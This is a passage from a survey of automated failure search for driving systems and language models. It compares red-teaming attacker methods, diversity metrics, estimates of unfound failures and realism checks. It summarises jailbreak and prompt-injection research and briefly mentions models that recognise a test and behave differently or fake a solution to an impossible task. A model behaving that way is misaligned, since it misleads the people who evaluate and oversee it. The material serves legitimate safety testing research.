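| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average harm score of a covered combination was about 0.7 for all three methods that train attackers, so the improvement there came almost entirely from covering more combinations. The test favours the new method, since only its reward uses the combinations that the table counts. The choice of judge seems to matter less, because the new method still had the highest total score on all three tested models when a different model relabelled the styles.

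Rainbow Teaming's low coverage is surprising because the method works by filling its own grid. One likely reason is that it assigns each prompt to a cell in advance and never checks whether the prompt belongs there, whereas Wang and colleagues had judges label the prompts afterwards.

### What a filled grid leaves out

More recent work uses finer grids. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, placed prompts on a grid of 625 cells according to how indirectly they put a request and how much authority the writer claimed. Each method had 15,000 queries. The table gives the number of cells filled and, of those, the number with a harm score above 0.5:

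| Method | Llama-3-8B, filled | Llama-3-8B, harmful | GPT-OSS-20B, filled | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 227 | 146 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 | 395 | 73 |
| TAP | 261 | 255 | 160 | 68 |
| Random prompts | 33 | 30 | 5 | 3 |

A search can fill many cells without finding many failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many harmful ones. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 452 cells, and none of them was harmful.

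Munshi and colleagues describe the 370 harmful cells on Llama-3-8B both as distinct niches of vulnerability and as one huge connected region. The second description is more useful to a developer, because two neighbouring cells may differ only in a slightly stronger claim of authority, and one repair could fix both.

A grid can also miss kinds of failure that its features don't describe. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to models that grade the steps of a written argument. Its grid combines five ways of corrupting an argument with five strengths, and the paper warns that such a grid does not cover all possible texts. Adding features helps, but each one multiplies the number of cells. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses three features with 6, 6 and 7 values, which gives 252 cells. Five features with ten values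 each would give 100,000.

Some researchers avoid a fixed grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into "species" by text similarity and uses the groups to decide which prompts can be combined to make new ones. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) also groups prompts into species. This approach doesn't require choosing features in advance, but the groups again depend on text similarity, which Wang and colleagues consider a poor guide to differences in strategy.

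### STELLAR-D and random sampling

STELLAR, the tool that encodes a request as a list of features, originally searched only for failures. Sorokin and colleagues added an archive, without a grid, and called the result STELLAR-D. A failing request enters the archive only if its text is far enough from everything already there. The evolutionary algorithm uses distance from the archive as an objective alongside the scores for bad answers.

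The program also replaces the lowest-ranked requests in each generation with new random combinations of features. This repopulation step, adapted from DeepJanus, keeps the population from becoming uniform. A variant called STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and picks the one furthest from the archive.

The comparison covered 18 combinations of application and language model and more than a million tests. The variants that seek diversity, STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS, usually found fewer failures than the original STELLAR. In two hours of malicious questions to GPT-4o, STELLAR-D found 96 failures and STELLAR-DS found 114, compared with 216 for STELLAR. On BMW's navigation assistant, STELLAR found an average of 196 failures across three models, STELLAR-D 143, STELLAR-DS 147 and random sampling 125.

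To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then counted the share of clusters that each method's failures reached:

| Application | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious questions | 50% | 60% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open system | 75% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW system | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
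| Car control, open system | 47% | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Car control, BMW system | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 78% |

The archive and the repopulation step recover the variety that the guided search had lost, but on average they produce no more variety than random sampling. This resembles the earlier result for NSGA-II on the valet parking system.

Random sampling does well here partly because people had already built variety into the features, and it draws combinations of them uniformly. In the experiment by Munshi and colleagues, however, 15,000 random prompts landed in only 33 of 625 cells. The variety of "random" tests of a language model therefore depends on the source of the prompts.

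The tie is also in coverage per failure, not per hour of searching. To compare the methods fairly, Sorokin and colleagues drew the same number of failures from each, limited by the method that had found the fewest. Most of STELLAR's 216 failures on GPT-4o therefore didn't count towards its coverage.

Which method finds more kinds of failure can depend on whether the methods are compared over equal numbers of failures or equal search time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are ten kinds of failure. In one hour, random sampling finds 20 failures, each equally likely to be any of the ten kinds. Guided search finds 100, each with a 70% chance of being one particular kind and a 30% chance split evenly among the other nine. In samples of 20 failures each, random sampling covers 8.8 kinds on average and guided search 5.4. Over the whole hour, guided search covers 9.7 kinds on average, because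 even the less common kinds tend to turn up several times.

The published coverage figures suggest that a tester who can examine only a few dozen failures loses little variety by sampling at random, if the features are good and failures are fairly frequent. When failures are rare, as in the aircraft encounters, a guided search with an archive is the better choice. The figures don't show which method would find more kinds of failure in two hours.

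Different clusters should also correspond to different problems in the product. The methods found about 30 failures per run in BMW's car-control prototype running on GPT-5. A BMW tester reviewed the clusters and merged them into six types. The most common was carrying out only part of a request. Others included changing something nobody had mentioned and confirming an action the assistant had not performed. The rarest was refusing a harmless request, such as "kill the fan".

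## How is the diversity of the failures found measured?

The BMW tester used their own judgment to merge clusters of failures into six types. Most studies instead use a formula to determine which failures belong together, and the choice of formula can change which of two sets of failures ranks as more diverse.

### Inputs, outcomes and causes

Failures can differ in their inputs, their outcomes or their underlying causes. Suppose a driving system ignores pedestrians until they step onto the road. A search might make the car hit a child in the rain, a jogger at dusk and someone pushing a pram at noon. The inputs differ, but the outcome is always a collision with a pedestrian, and the cause is the same, so one repair would prevent all three. Similar crashes can also have different causes. In one rear-end crash, the camera might miss the vehicle ahead, while in another the car might brake too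 late.

*ASPIRE* (2026), which presents a red-teaming tool for agents, classifies each vulnerability separately by its consequence (such as stolen credentials), the method of attack and where the attacker hid the instructions (such as in an email). The consequence is an outcome, and the other two describe the input. For driving simulators, *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes counting valid failures, distinct failure modes and duplicates separately.

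Causes are the hardest to count. Two failures share a cause if one repair removes both, but researchers have to make the repair to find out. Retraining a neural network on one failure can also change how it handles many unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore usually measure inputs or outcomes and assume these reflect the causes.

### Distances between scenarios and between texts

A common measure is the average distance between all pairs of failures. For *n* failures it is

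$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

For driving scenarios, *d* can be the straight-line distance between two lists of parameters, after dividing each parameter by its range. Without this division, a difference of 5 km/h in speed would outweigh a difference of 2 seconds in timing just because 5 is the larger number. Even with it, every parameter counts equally, whether or not it affects the failure. *Dynasto* (2026) gives the example of two runs that can appear to be distinct failures because another car cuts in at slightly different sideways positions, although the same thing happens in both. Dynasto instead describes each run by its events, such as braking and accelerating, and groups runs with similar events.

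For prompts, researchers often use self-BLEU, which is based on a score for machine translation. A program computes the share $p_k$ of a prompt's *k*-word sequences that also occur in the other prompts, then combines the shares for lengths up to *N*:

$$\text{BLEU} = b \cdot (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

Here *b* is a penalty for prompts shorter than the ones they are compared with. Self-BLEU is the average over all prompts, and the diversity score is 1 − self-BLEU. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses it as its main diversity measure, comparing only single words, to match earlier red-teaming work.

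Diversity scores based on word overlap can be low for requests with opposite meanings and high for requests with nearly the same meaning. "Book a table for two tonight" shares five of its six words with "Cancel a table for two tonight", so their diversity is only 0.17. The first request shares only two words with "Reserve seats for a couple this evening", so their diversity is about 0.72.

Embeddings can capture such similarities in meaning. The usual distance between two texts with embeddings φ(*x*) and φ(*y*) is the cosine distance:

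$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert}$$

But texts can be far apart on this measure and still belong to the same few categories. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports this pattern for attackers trained with a novelty reward or with GFlowNets.

Tava (2026) used cosine distance to measure how varied an attacker model's prompts were during reinforcement learning, in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava averaged the distances between prompts for the same request and divided this average by the untrained attacker's. In three training runs, the ratio ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the attacker's success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In one run, the ratio had reached 1.66 after the second update, so anyone who measured only then would have concluded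 that training made the attacks more varied.

The ratio doesn't show what kind of variety the attacker lost. Suppose the eight prompts for a request start out equally far apart and the ratio falls to 0.64. All eight may have moved 36% closer together. Or five may have become identical while the other three kept their original distance from every other prompt, which leaves 18 of the 28 pairs unchanged. The attacker might still have eight strategies in the first case, but only four in the second.

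In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on simulated data and on sentences from Wikipedia. They separated diversity into variety (how many topics there are), balance (how evenly the sentences are spread over them) and disparity (how different the topics are). They changed one of these at a time and checked whether each measure ranked the resulting collections correctly. They advise against using average distance, which several other measures outperformed on all three.

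The results also depended on the embedding model. Average distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. These results come from Wikipedia sentences and may not hold for attack prompts, but a red-teaming study that reports only an average distance should at least repeat the calculation with a second embedding model.

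### Cells, clusters and the Vendi score

Other measures sort failures into categories. Grid coverage is the fraction of a grid's cells that contain a failure. It depends on where the boundaries between cells are. If there is a boundary at every multiple of 10 km/h, crashes at 49 and 51 km/h count as two kinds, while crashes at 51 and 59 km/h count as one.

Clustering groups similar failures without a fixed grid. The number of clusters shows how many groups there are, and the Shannon entropy also reflects how evenly the failures are spread over them:

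$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of failures in cluster *i*. The exponential $e^H$ is the effective number of clusters. It is 2 for two equal clusters, but only 1.1 if one cluster holds 98 failures and the other 2. *ASPIRE* divides *H* by ln *K*, where *K* is the number of categories, to get a score between 0 and 1. It also reports the Gini–Simpson index, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is the chance that two randomly drawn failures belong to different categories. Both scores give little weight to a rare category, even if it contains the most serious failure.

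The ranking of methods by entropy can change between scenarios. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a rough simulator with a detailed one to test driving systems. When another car cut in, its failures had the highest entropy of all the methods compared, but a competing method's failures had higher entropy in an emergency-braking scenario.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, doesn't require assigning failures to clusters. It starts from a table *K* of the similarities between all pairs of failures, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. A program divides the table by *n* and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which describe how the failures are spread over independent directions of variation. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the entropy formula applies to them:

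$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all failures are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. A score of 4 means the set is as diverse as four completely different failures. The score doesn't require cell boundaries or a clustering threshold, but someone still has to choose how to measure similarity.

### How the ranking can flip

In a made-up example, suite A contains 100 failures in two equal clusters, and suite B contains 20 failures in ten clusters of two. Failures in the same cluster are identical. The distance between A's two clusters is 1, and any two of B's clusters are 0.4 apart. Similarity is 1 minus distance.

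| Measure | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 20 |
| Average distance | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Clusters, if failures less than 0.3 apart are merged | 2 | 10 |
| Clusters, if failures less than 0.5 apart are merged | 2 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Suite A has the larger average distance because about half of its pairs are 1 apart. In suite B, 180 of the 190 pairs lie in different clusters, but they are only 0.4 apart. In the terms used by Su and colleagues, B has more variety and A has more disparity. Raising the clustering threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 merges all of B into one cluster, so A then has more clusters than B. A developer would learn more from B if its original ten clusters need ten repairs, and more from A if B's clusters are all versions of one fault, but we can't tell which is the case from the numbers in the table.

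The same thing happens with real attacks. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, present a more stable way to train attackers with GFlowNets. They compared it with other methods on a small Qwen model, using 1,024 prompts per method, and clustered the successful prompts in several ways:

| Method | Successful prompts | Clusters, greedy method | Clusters, HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
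| GFlowNets | 962 | 15 | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 |

The greedy method starts a new cluster whenever a prompt is not similar enough to any existing cluster. By this method, Jailbreak-R1 found five times as many kinds of attack as GFlowNets, but by HDBSCAN it found fewer than half as many as GFlowNets. HDBSCAN forms clusters only where several prompts lie close together, so it probably leaves out most of Jailbreak-R1's isolated prompts.

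Stable-GFlowNet has the most clusters either way, partly because it has about twelve times as many successful prompts as Jailbreak-R1. Its diversity score based on embeddings is only 0.48, compared with 0.80 for Jailbreak-R1.

### Do diversity scores predict what a repair will fix?

Kwon and colleagues also trained the tested model to refuse one method's prompts, then attacked it with another method. Before this training, GFlowNets and Stable-GFlowNet each succeeded more than 90% of the time. The numbers below are averages over three runs:

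| Prompts used for the repair | Embedding diversity | Clusters, greedy method | GFlowNets success after repair | Stable-GFlowNet success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNets | 0.33 | 18 | 5% | 23% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.79 | 33 | 64% | 83% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.80 | 75 | 20% | 56% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.48 | 134 | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Embedding diversity was a poor predictor of protection here, because the two sets with the highest scores protected least. The cluster count correctly ranks Stable-GFlowNet first, but it ranks GFlowNets last even though its prompts protected better than those of Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1. The test favours the two GFlowNet methods because they train similar attackers, so a defence against one is likely to help against the other. A fairer test would use attacks from a method unrelated to any of the four.

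Studies of neural networks that classify inputs disagree about the value of diversity. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that more diverse test sets revealed more faults in all 30 configurations tested when it measured diversity as the volume the inputs span in feature space. But the study approximated faults by clustering misclassified inputs, so it mainly shows that one measure of variety correlates with another.

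Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that diversity was a particularly weak guide to failures caused by small changes to an input. Measures aimed directly at misclassification consistently did better. But the researchers studied which inputs would fail, not how many distinct faults the failures represent. None of the three studies counts the separate repairs developers had to make, which would be the most direct test.

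### Estimating what remains unfound

Even a varied set of failures doesn't show how much the search has missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they haven't seen. A common solution comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose wartime work on the Enigma cipher The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is

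$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. If 12 of 200 independently sampled failures are the only one of their type, the next failure has about a 6% chance of being new.

This is because the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, so each of the 200 failures was equally likely to come last. The last failure was of a new type only if no other failure shared its type, which is true of 12 of the 200. The chance that the 200th failure was new is therefore about 6%, and the chance for the 201st is almost the same.

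This is the probability of a new type, not the number of types still missing. One undiscovered type might account for the whole 6%, or there might be sixty that each make up 0.1% of failures. Chao's estimator, also from ecology, gives a lower bound on the number missing, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $f_2$ the number seen twice. With 12 types seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimate is that at least 12 are missing.

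The 6% also applies to each new failure, not each new test, so if 2% of tests fail, the next test has only about a 0.12% chance of revealing a new type. The estimate depends on how the failures are sorted into types. It is 100% if every failure counts as its own type and 0% if all 200 count as one.

Small samples make the estimate imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound on the error that holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

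$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes more than 10,000 failures. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller. Suites A and B both get an estimate of 0% because neither has a type that occurs only once. But a type that makes up 5% of all failures would have a 36% chance of being absent from suite B's 20 failures.

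*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find crashes and security flaws in software. It treats each input as an individual organism, whose species can be the path the input takes through the software. If fuzzing has found no flaw so far, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a flaw.

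A single input often reaches many pieces of code for the first time, which can distort the Good–Turing estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program. This brings the number of pieces of code reached exactly once to 1,021, so the formula returns 1,021/100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same change would suit red-teaming conversations in which a model fails in several ways at once.

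### When the search learns from its results

Good–Turing assumes that earlier results don't influence later samples, but a guided search uses its results to choose what to try next. Suppose it makes a small change to each of the 12 one-off failures and gets 12 more failures of the same types. No type now occurs only once, so the estimate falls from 6% to 0% although the search has explored nothing new. In an archive that discards duplicates, every failure is the only one of its type, so the estimate is always 100%.

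Fuzzing researchers call this adaptive bias and have proposed several corrections. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) introduced two classes of estimators that account for the chance of finding a specific error rising as the search adapts. Another proposal is to wait until the number of pieces of code reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice, on the theory that feedback then has little influence on the search.

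*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this theory. The researchers intend to compare guided fuzzing with the same fuzzing without feedback, and to use artificial programs whose total amount of reachable code is known. They cite earlier evidence that estimators give totals that are too low. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), by several of the same researchers, describes existing estimators as unstable and often too high. A tester therefore can't correct the estimates by adding a safety margin in one direction.

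Applications of Good–Turing to driving failures or red-teaming are hard to find. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) comes close by adapting it to machine-learning systems that process sensor data on local devices. It estimates how often such a system will meet situations that are rare or missing in its data, but it doesn't count types of failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the method to facts that appear only once in a model's training data. For driving, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the failures found with the true distribution of failures, which requires a scenario simple enough for that distribution to be known.

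Testers in either field could keep using guided search to find failures and use a separate random sample to estimate what is missing. *NOVA* (2026), which studies AI systems that search for new knowledge, notes that a Good–Turing estimate applies only to the current version of a generator that keeps changing. The attacker model, or the distribution of scenario parameters, would therefore have to stay fixed during sampling. The half a million questions that Perez and colleagues sampled from an unchanged attacker come close to meeting this condition, but the questions from their reinforcement-learning runs don't, because the attacker changed during training. Even with a fixed attacker, the estimate would cover only the kinds of failure that attacker can produce.

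## When is a failure found by search realistic?

A search can return dozens of varied failures that would never happen on a road or in a real conversation. Testers judge realism by four criteria, and a failure can meet some but not others.

| Demand | Driving failure that doesn't meet it | Language-model failure that doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The input could occur | A pedestrian jumps three metres sideways in a tenth of a second | A tool returns a result that the real tool could never return |
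| The input isn't absurdly improbable | All sensors but one fail just as a child runs into the road | An ordinary user sends a string of unrelated word fragments |
| The system could have avoided the failure | A pedestrian walks into a stationary car | The judge expects a fact that the model had no way of knowing |
| The test environment behaves like the real one | Simulated tyres grip less than real ones | The model recognises the test and behaves differently |

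### Limits on what the search may try

The simplest way to exclude impossible inputs is never to simulate them. Biagiola and colleagues define each test road by a list of points and reject roads that cross themselves or leave a square of fixed size. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses language models to write traffic scenarios for the CARLA simulator. A scenario can send other vehicles only to eight zones around the tested car, at up to 60 miles per hour. The simulator drives each vehicle to its zone, so no vehicle can jump from one place to another.

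Physical limits still allow very odd behaviour. A pedestrian who walks into a stationary car breaks no law of physics, so testers also use traffic rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule set that Corso and colleagues used to assign blame, defines a safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

$$d = v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_2^2}{2B}$$

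Here $v_1$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_2$ the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at its maximum, *B*.

Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay. With their values for acceleration and braking, a car at 20 metres per second behind one at 15 metres per second needs a gap of about 13 metres. With a response time of one second, it would need about 36 metres. A car that leaves a 20-metre gap is therefore driving safely if the response time is set to zero, but dangerously if it is set to one second. Corso and colleagues warn that developers should choose these values carefully because they affect which failures the search finds.

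Adaptive stress testing penalises improbable behaviour, but the penalty only ranks failures. If the only possible collision requires ten rare events in a row, the search will still return it. A tester could set a minimum log-probability for the whole path, but this can let through absurd events. Suppose a run has 50 time steps, each with one disturbance drawn from a normal distribution. Ignoring a constant, each step contributes −0.5 on average, so an ordinary random run has a log-probability of about −25. A path with one disturbance of 7 standard deviations and the other 49 at zero scores −24.5, which is slightly higher, although a disturbance that large occurs about once in 400 billion draws. A filter therefore needs a limit on each disturbance as well as on the total log-probability.

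Independent bell curves are also a crude model of how people drive. Some researchers model other drivers from recordings of real traffic, but Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, point out that recordings of rare and dangerous situations can be hard to collect. They instead used reinforcement learning to train simulated drivers to follow a route without hitting anything. They then selected 50 that behaved as differently from one another as possible and succeeded in at least 90% of trial runs. None of the drivers had learned to cause crashes, but one occasionally left its route and headed straight for the tested car. Because the drivers learned in a simulator, they may not drive like real people.

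### Could the car have avoided the crash?

Some searches are designed with avoidability in mind. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 review, describes a search that looks for collisions the car could almost have avoided. Another search generates only rear-end collisions that the tested car causes, so nobody has to work out who was to blame.

After a crash, Nishiyama and colleagues check whether it was avoidable. They rewind the simulation by two seconds and try up to 100 other settings of the tested driving software. If none of these prevents the crash, they replace the software with a substitute driver. At every step, this driver compares 30 random actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk of a collision. The other vehicles react to the new behaviour instead of repeating their earlier movements.

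They tested two kinds of junction, with 15,000 runs for each row of the table:

| Junction | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only by the substitute driver | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns right | Similar to each other | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns right | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar to each other | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
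| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The varied drivers caused more collisions, and a larger share of them were avoidable. In one avoidable crash, the car in front stopped suddenly in the middle of a turn. The tested car braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the software checked only a narrow angle ahead. A wider angle should have prevented this crash, although it might cause problems elsewhere.

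"Not avoided" means only that neither method found a way to prevent the collision in the last two seconds. Slowing down earlier might have prevented it. But the tested car drove at no more than 2 metres per second and could always stop within those two seconds, so in many of these collisions another vehicle probably drove into it.

Ghazal and colleagues use a cheaper check that requires no further simulation. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance in metres is

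$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

which gives about 32 metres at 20 metres per second. The formula leaves out reaction time, and free space to the side counts even if it opens up an instant before the impact. Ghazal and colleagues call the result weak evidence that a developer could fix the problem. For CARLA's built-in driver, 39.8% of their collisions were avoidable under one policy for the car's speed and 80.3% under another. The share therefore depends on how the tested car drives as well as on the search.

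Regulators need a standard that doesn't depend on one product, so they compare the car with a careful human driver. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways under limited conditions. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that, for three types of event, the regulation provides two driver models for separating preventable from unpreventable situations.

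The reference drivers differ considerably. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares four of them. One, based on the regulation, waits until the time to collision falls below a threshold, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. Another can brake gently as soon as either of two danger measures rises above zero.

Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead and drives 10 metres per second slower than the tested car. If the reference driver starts to react at once, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, the gap shrinks by 11.8 metres before the speeds match, so the crash counts as preventable. With a reaction time of one second, the driver needs 18.3 metres, so the same crash counts as unpreventable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) confirms that the estimated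 chance of preventing a collision depends strongly on the driver model. It suggests adjusting the models to match how people drive in simulators and comparing the results with accident data.

The choice of driver model may soon matter for more vehicles. A January 2026 draft of global rules for automated driving requires performance "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A UN forum approved the rules in June. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft UN Regulation, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months. Manufacturers will also have to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear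 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Replaying failures in another simulator

Even an avoidable crash may result from the simulator's physics or graphics. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives an example in which the same software drives the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG.

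Biagiola and colleagues tested whether two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, predict failures better together than one does alone. They compared the results with those from a digital twin, which simulates one specific vehicle, here a 1:16-scale electric car. They grouped similar roads into cells and, for each cell, multiplied the share of roads that failed in BeamNG by the share that failed in Udacity. In one cell, no roads failed in BeamNG and some failed in Udacity, so the product was zero, and none failed in the digital twin. In another cell, every road failed in both simulators, so the product was one, and half failed in the twin.

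They tested three lane-keeping networks, each with plain simulated images and with images that another network had made more lifelike. The table shows how well the failure rates correlated with those in the twin, where 1 would be perfect:

| Network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Plain | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Dave-2 | Lifelike | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
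| Chauffeur | Plain | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Chauffeur | Lifelike | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Plain | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Epoch | Lifelike | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination did best in four of the six cases, but in two of those its lead was 0.01 or less. Its main benefit is that it usually does better than the worse simulator, which a tester might otherwise have picked. The correlations were mostly lower for the lifelike images, perhaps because the networks trained on them drove better, so there were fewer failures to compare.

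*Simulator Ensembles* presents MultiSim, which runs every road in two simulators during the search. The researchers replayed a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in a single simulator.

The comparison favors MultiSim because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to pass only one more check, while those from a single simulator had to pass two. It therefore doesn't show that MultiSim is much better at finding valid failures. If each additional simulator confirmed 70% of failures independently, 49% would pass two checks, which is close to the 47% observed. The averages also combine very different results. The combination of BeamNG and Donkey produced 99% valid failures for one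 driving system and 98% for another, but only 25% for the third.

Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than a test on a real road. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, so they may share errors. Requiring agreement can also discard a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

### Plausible prompts and plausible users

A language model could receive almost any prompt, because users can type or paste any text. Its failures are also usually avoidable. Even if a programming task is impossible, the model can say so instead of faking a solution. Realism filters for text are therefore mostly about how likely a prompt is.

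A fluency filter rejects prompts that don't read like ordinary language. It usually relies on perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability $p_i$ of each token given the tokens before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Big)$$

A text has a perplexity of 20 under a language model if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20. Gradient-based attacks such as GCG add jumbled strings to a prompt, and these typically have a much higher perplexity, so a perplexity filter can remove them. The filter may also remove misspelt questions and pasted error messages, which real users often send, and it easily passes a polished request that no user would make.

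Testers can instead start from existing text and limit how much the search changes it. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They made zero to five edits of each of four types (synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation changes), which gives 1,296 possible combinations. They used NSGA-II to search for combinations that reduce the model's accuracy the most while keeping the text as similar as possible to the original. They measured similarity with two scores, one that compares sequences of characters and one that uses a language model to compare meaning.

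A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a fair test, because a small edit can change the correct answer. The score also doesn't measure how often users make a particular combination of edits.

Other methods restrict the user instead of the wording. A simple example is STELLAR, which removes nonsensical requests. For whole conversations, testers can give a language model a user's background and goals and ask it to play that user, but such simulated users tend to be too cooperative. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) studied a mental health chatbot called Ash and found that models given only instructions rarely resisted its suggestions, so they exposed far fewer of its problems than real users did.

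Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a simulator on up to 160,000 real sessions and then improved it in three rounds. In each round:

1. The simulator holds conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these conversations from real ones. After each user message, it estimates the probability *p* that the conversation is real.
3. The program scores each message by how much it changed the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A message that lowers *p* from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −1.25.
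4. For the two worst messages in a conversation, the simulator writes eight alternatives. If the best one has a positive score and the original a negative one, the pair becomes training data.
5. The simulator learns to prefer the better message in each pair.

People shown a real and a simulated conversation side by side identified the real one 67% of the time before these rounds and 55% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The discriminator still did better than chance against the final simulator, especially in longer conversations. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), it scored 5.5 after one user message and 33.9 after ten. So a simulated user who fools people may still differ from real users in ways that matter over a long conversation.

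Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the simulator predicts failures by comparing the share of problematic replies in simulated and real conversations for 14 versions of the chatbot. The correlation was 0.528 before the three rounds, 0.818 after the second and 0.781 after the third. With only 14 chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. An untrained Llama model exposed too few problems overall but still ranked the chatbots fairly well. Its correlation was 0.629, higher than the trained simulator's before the three rounds.

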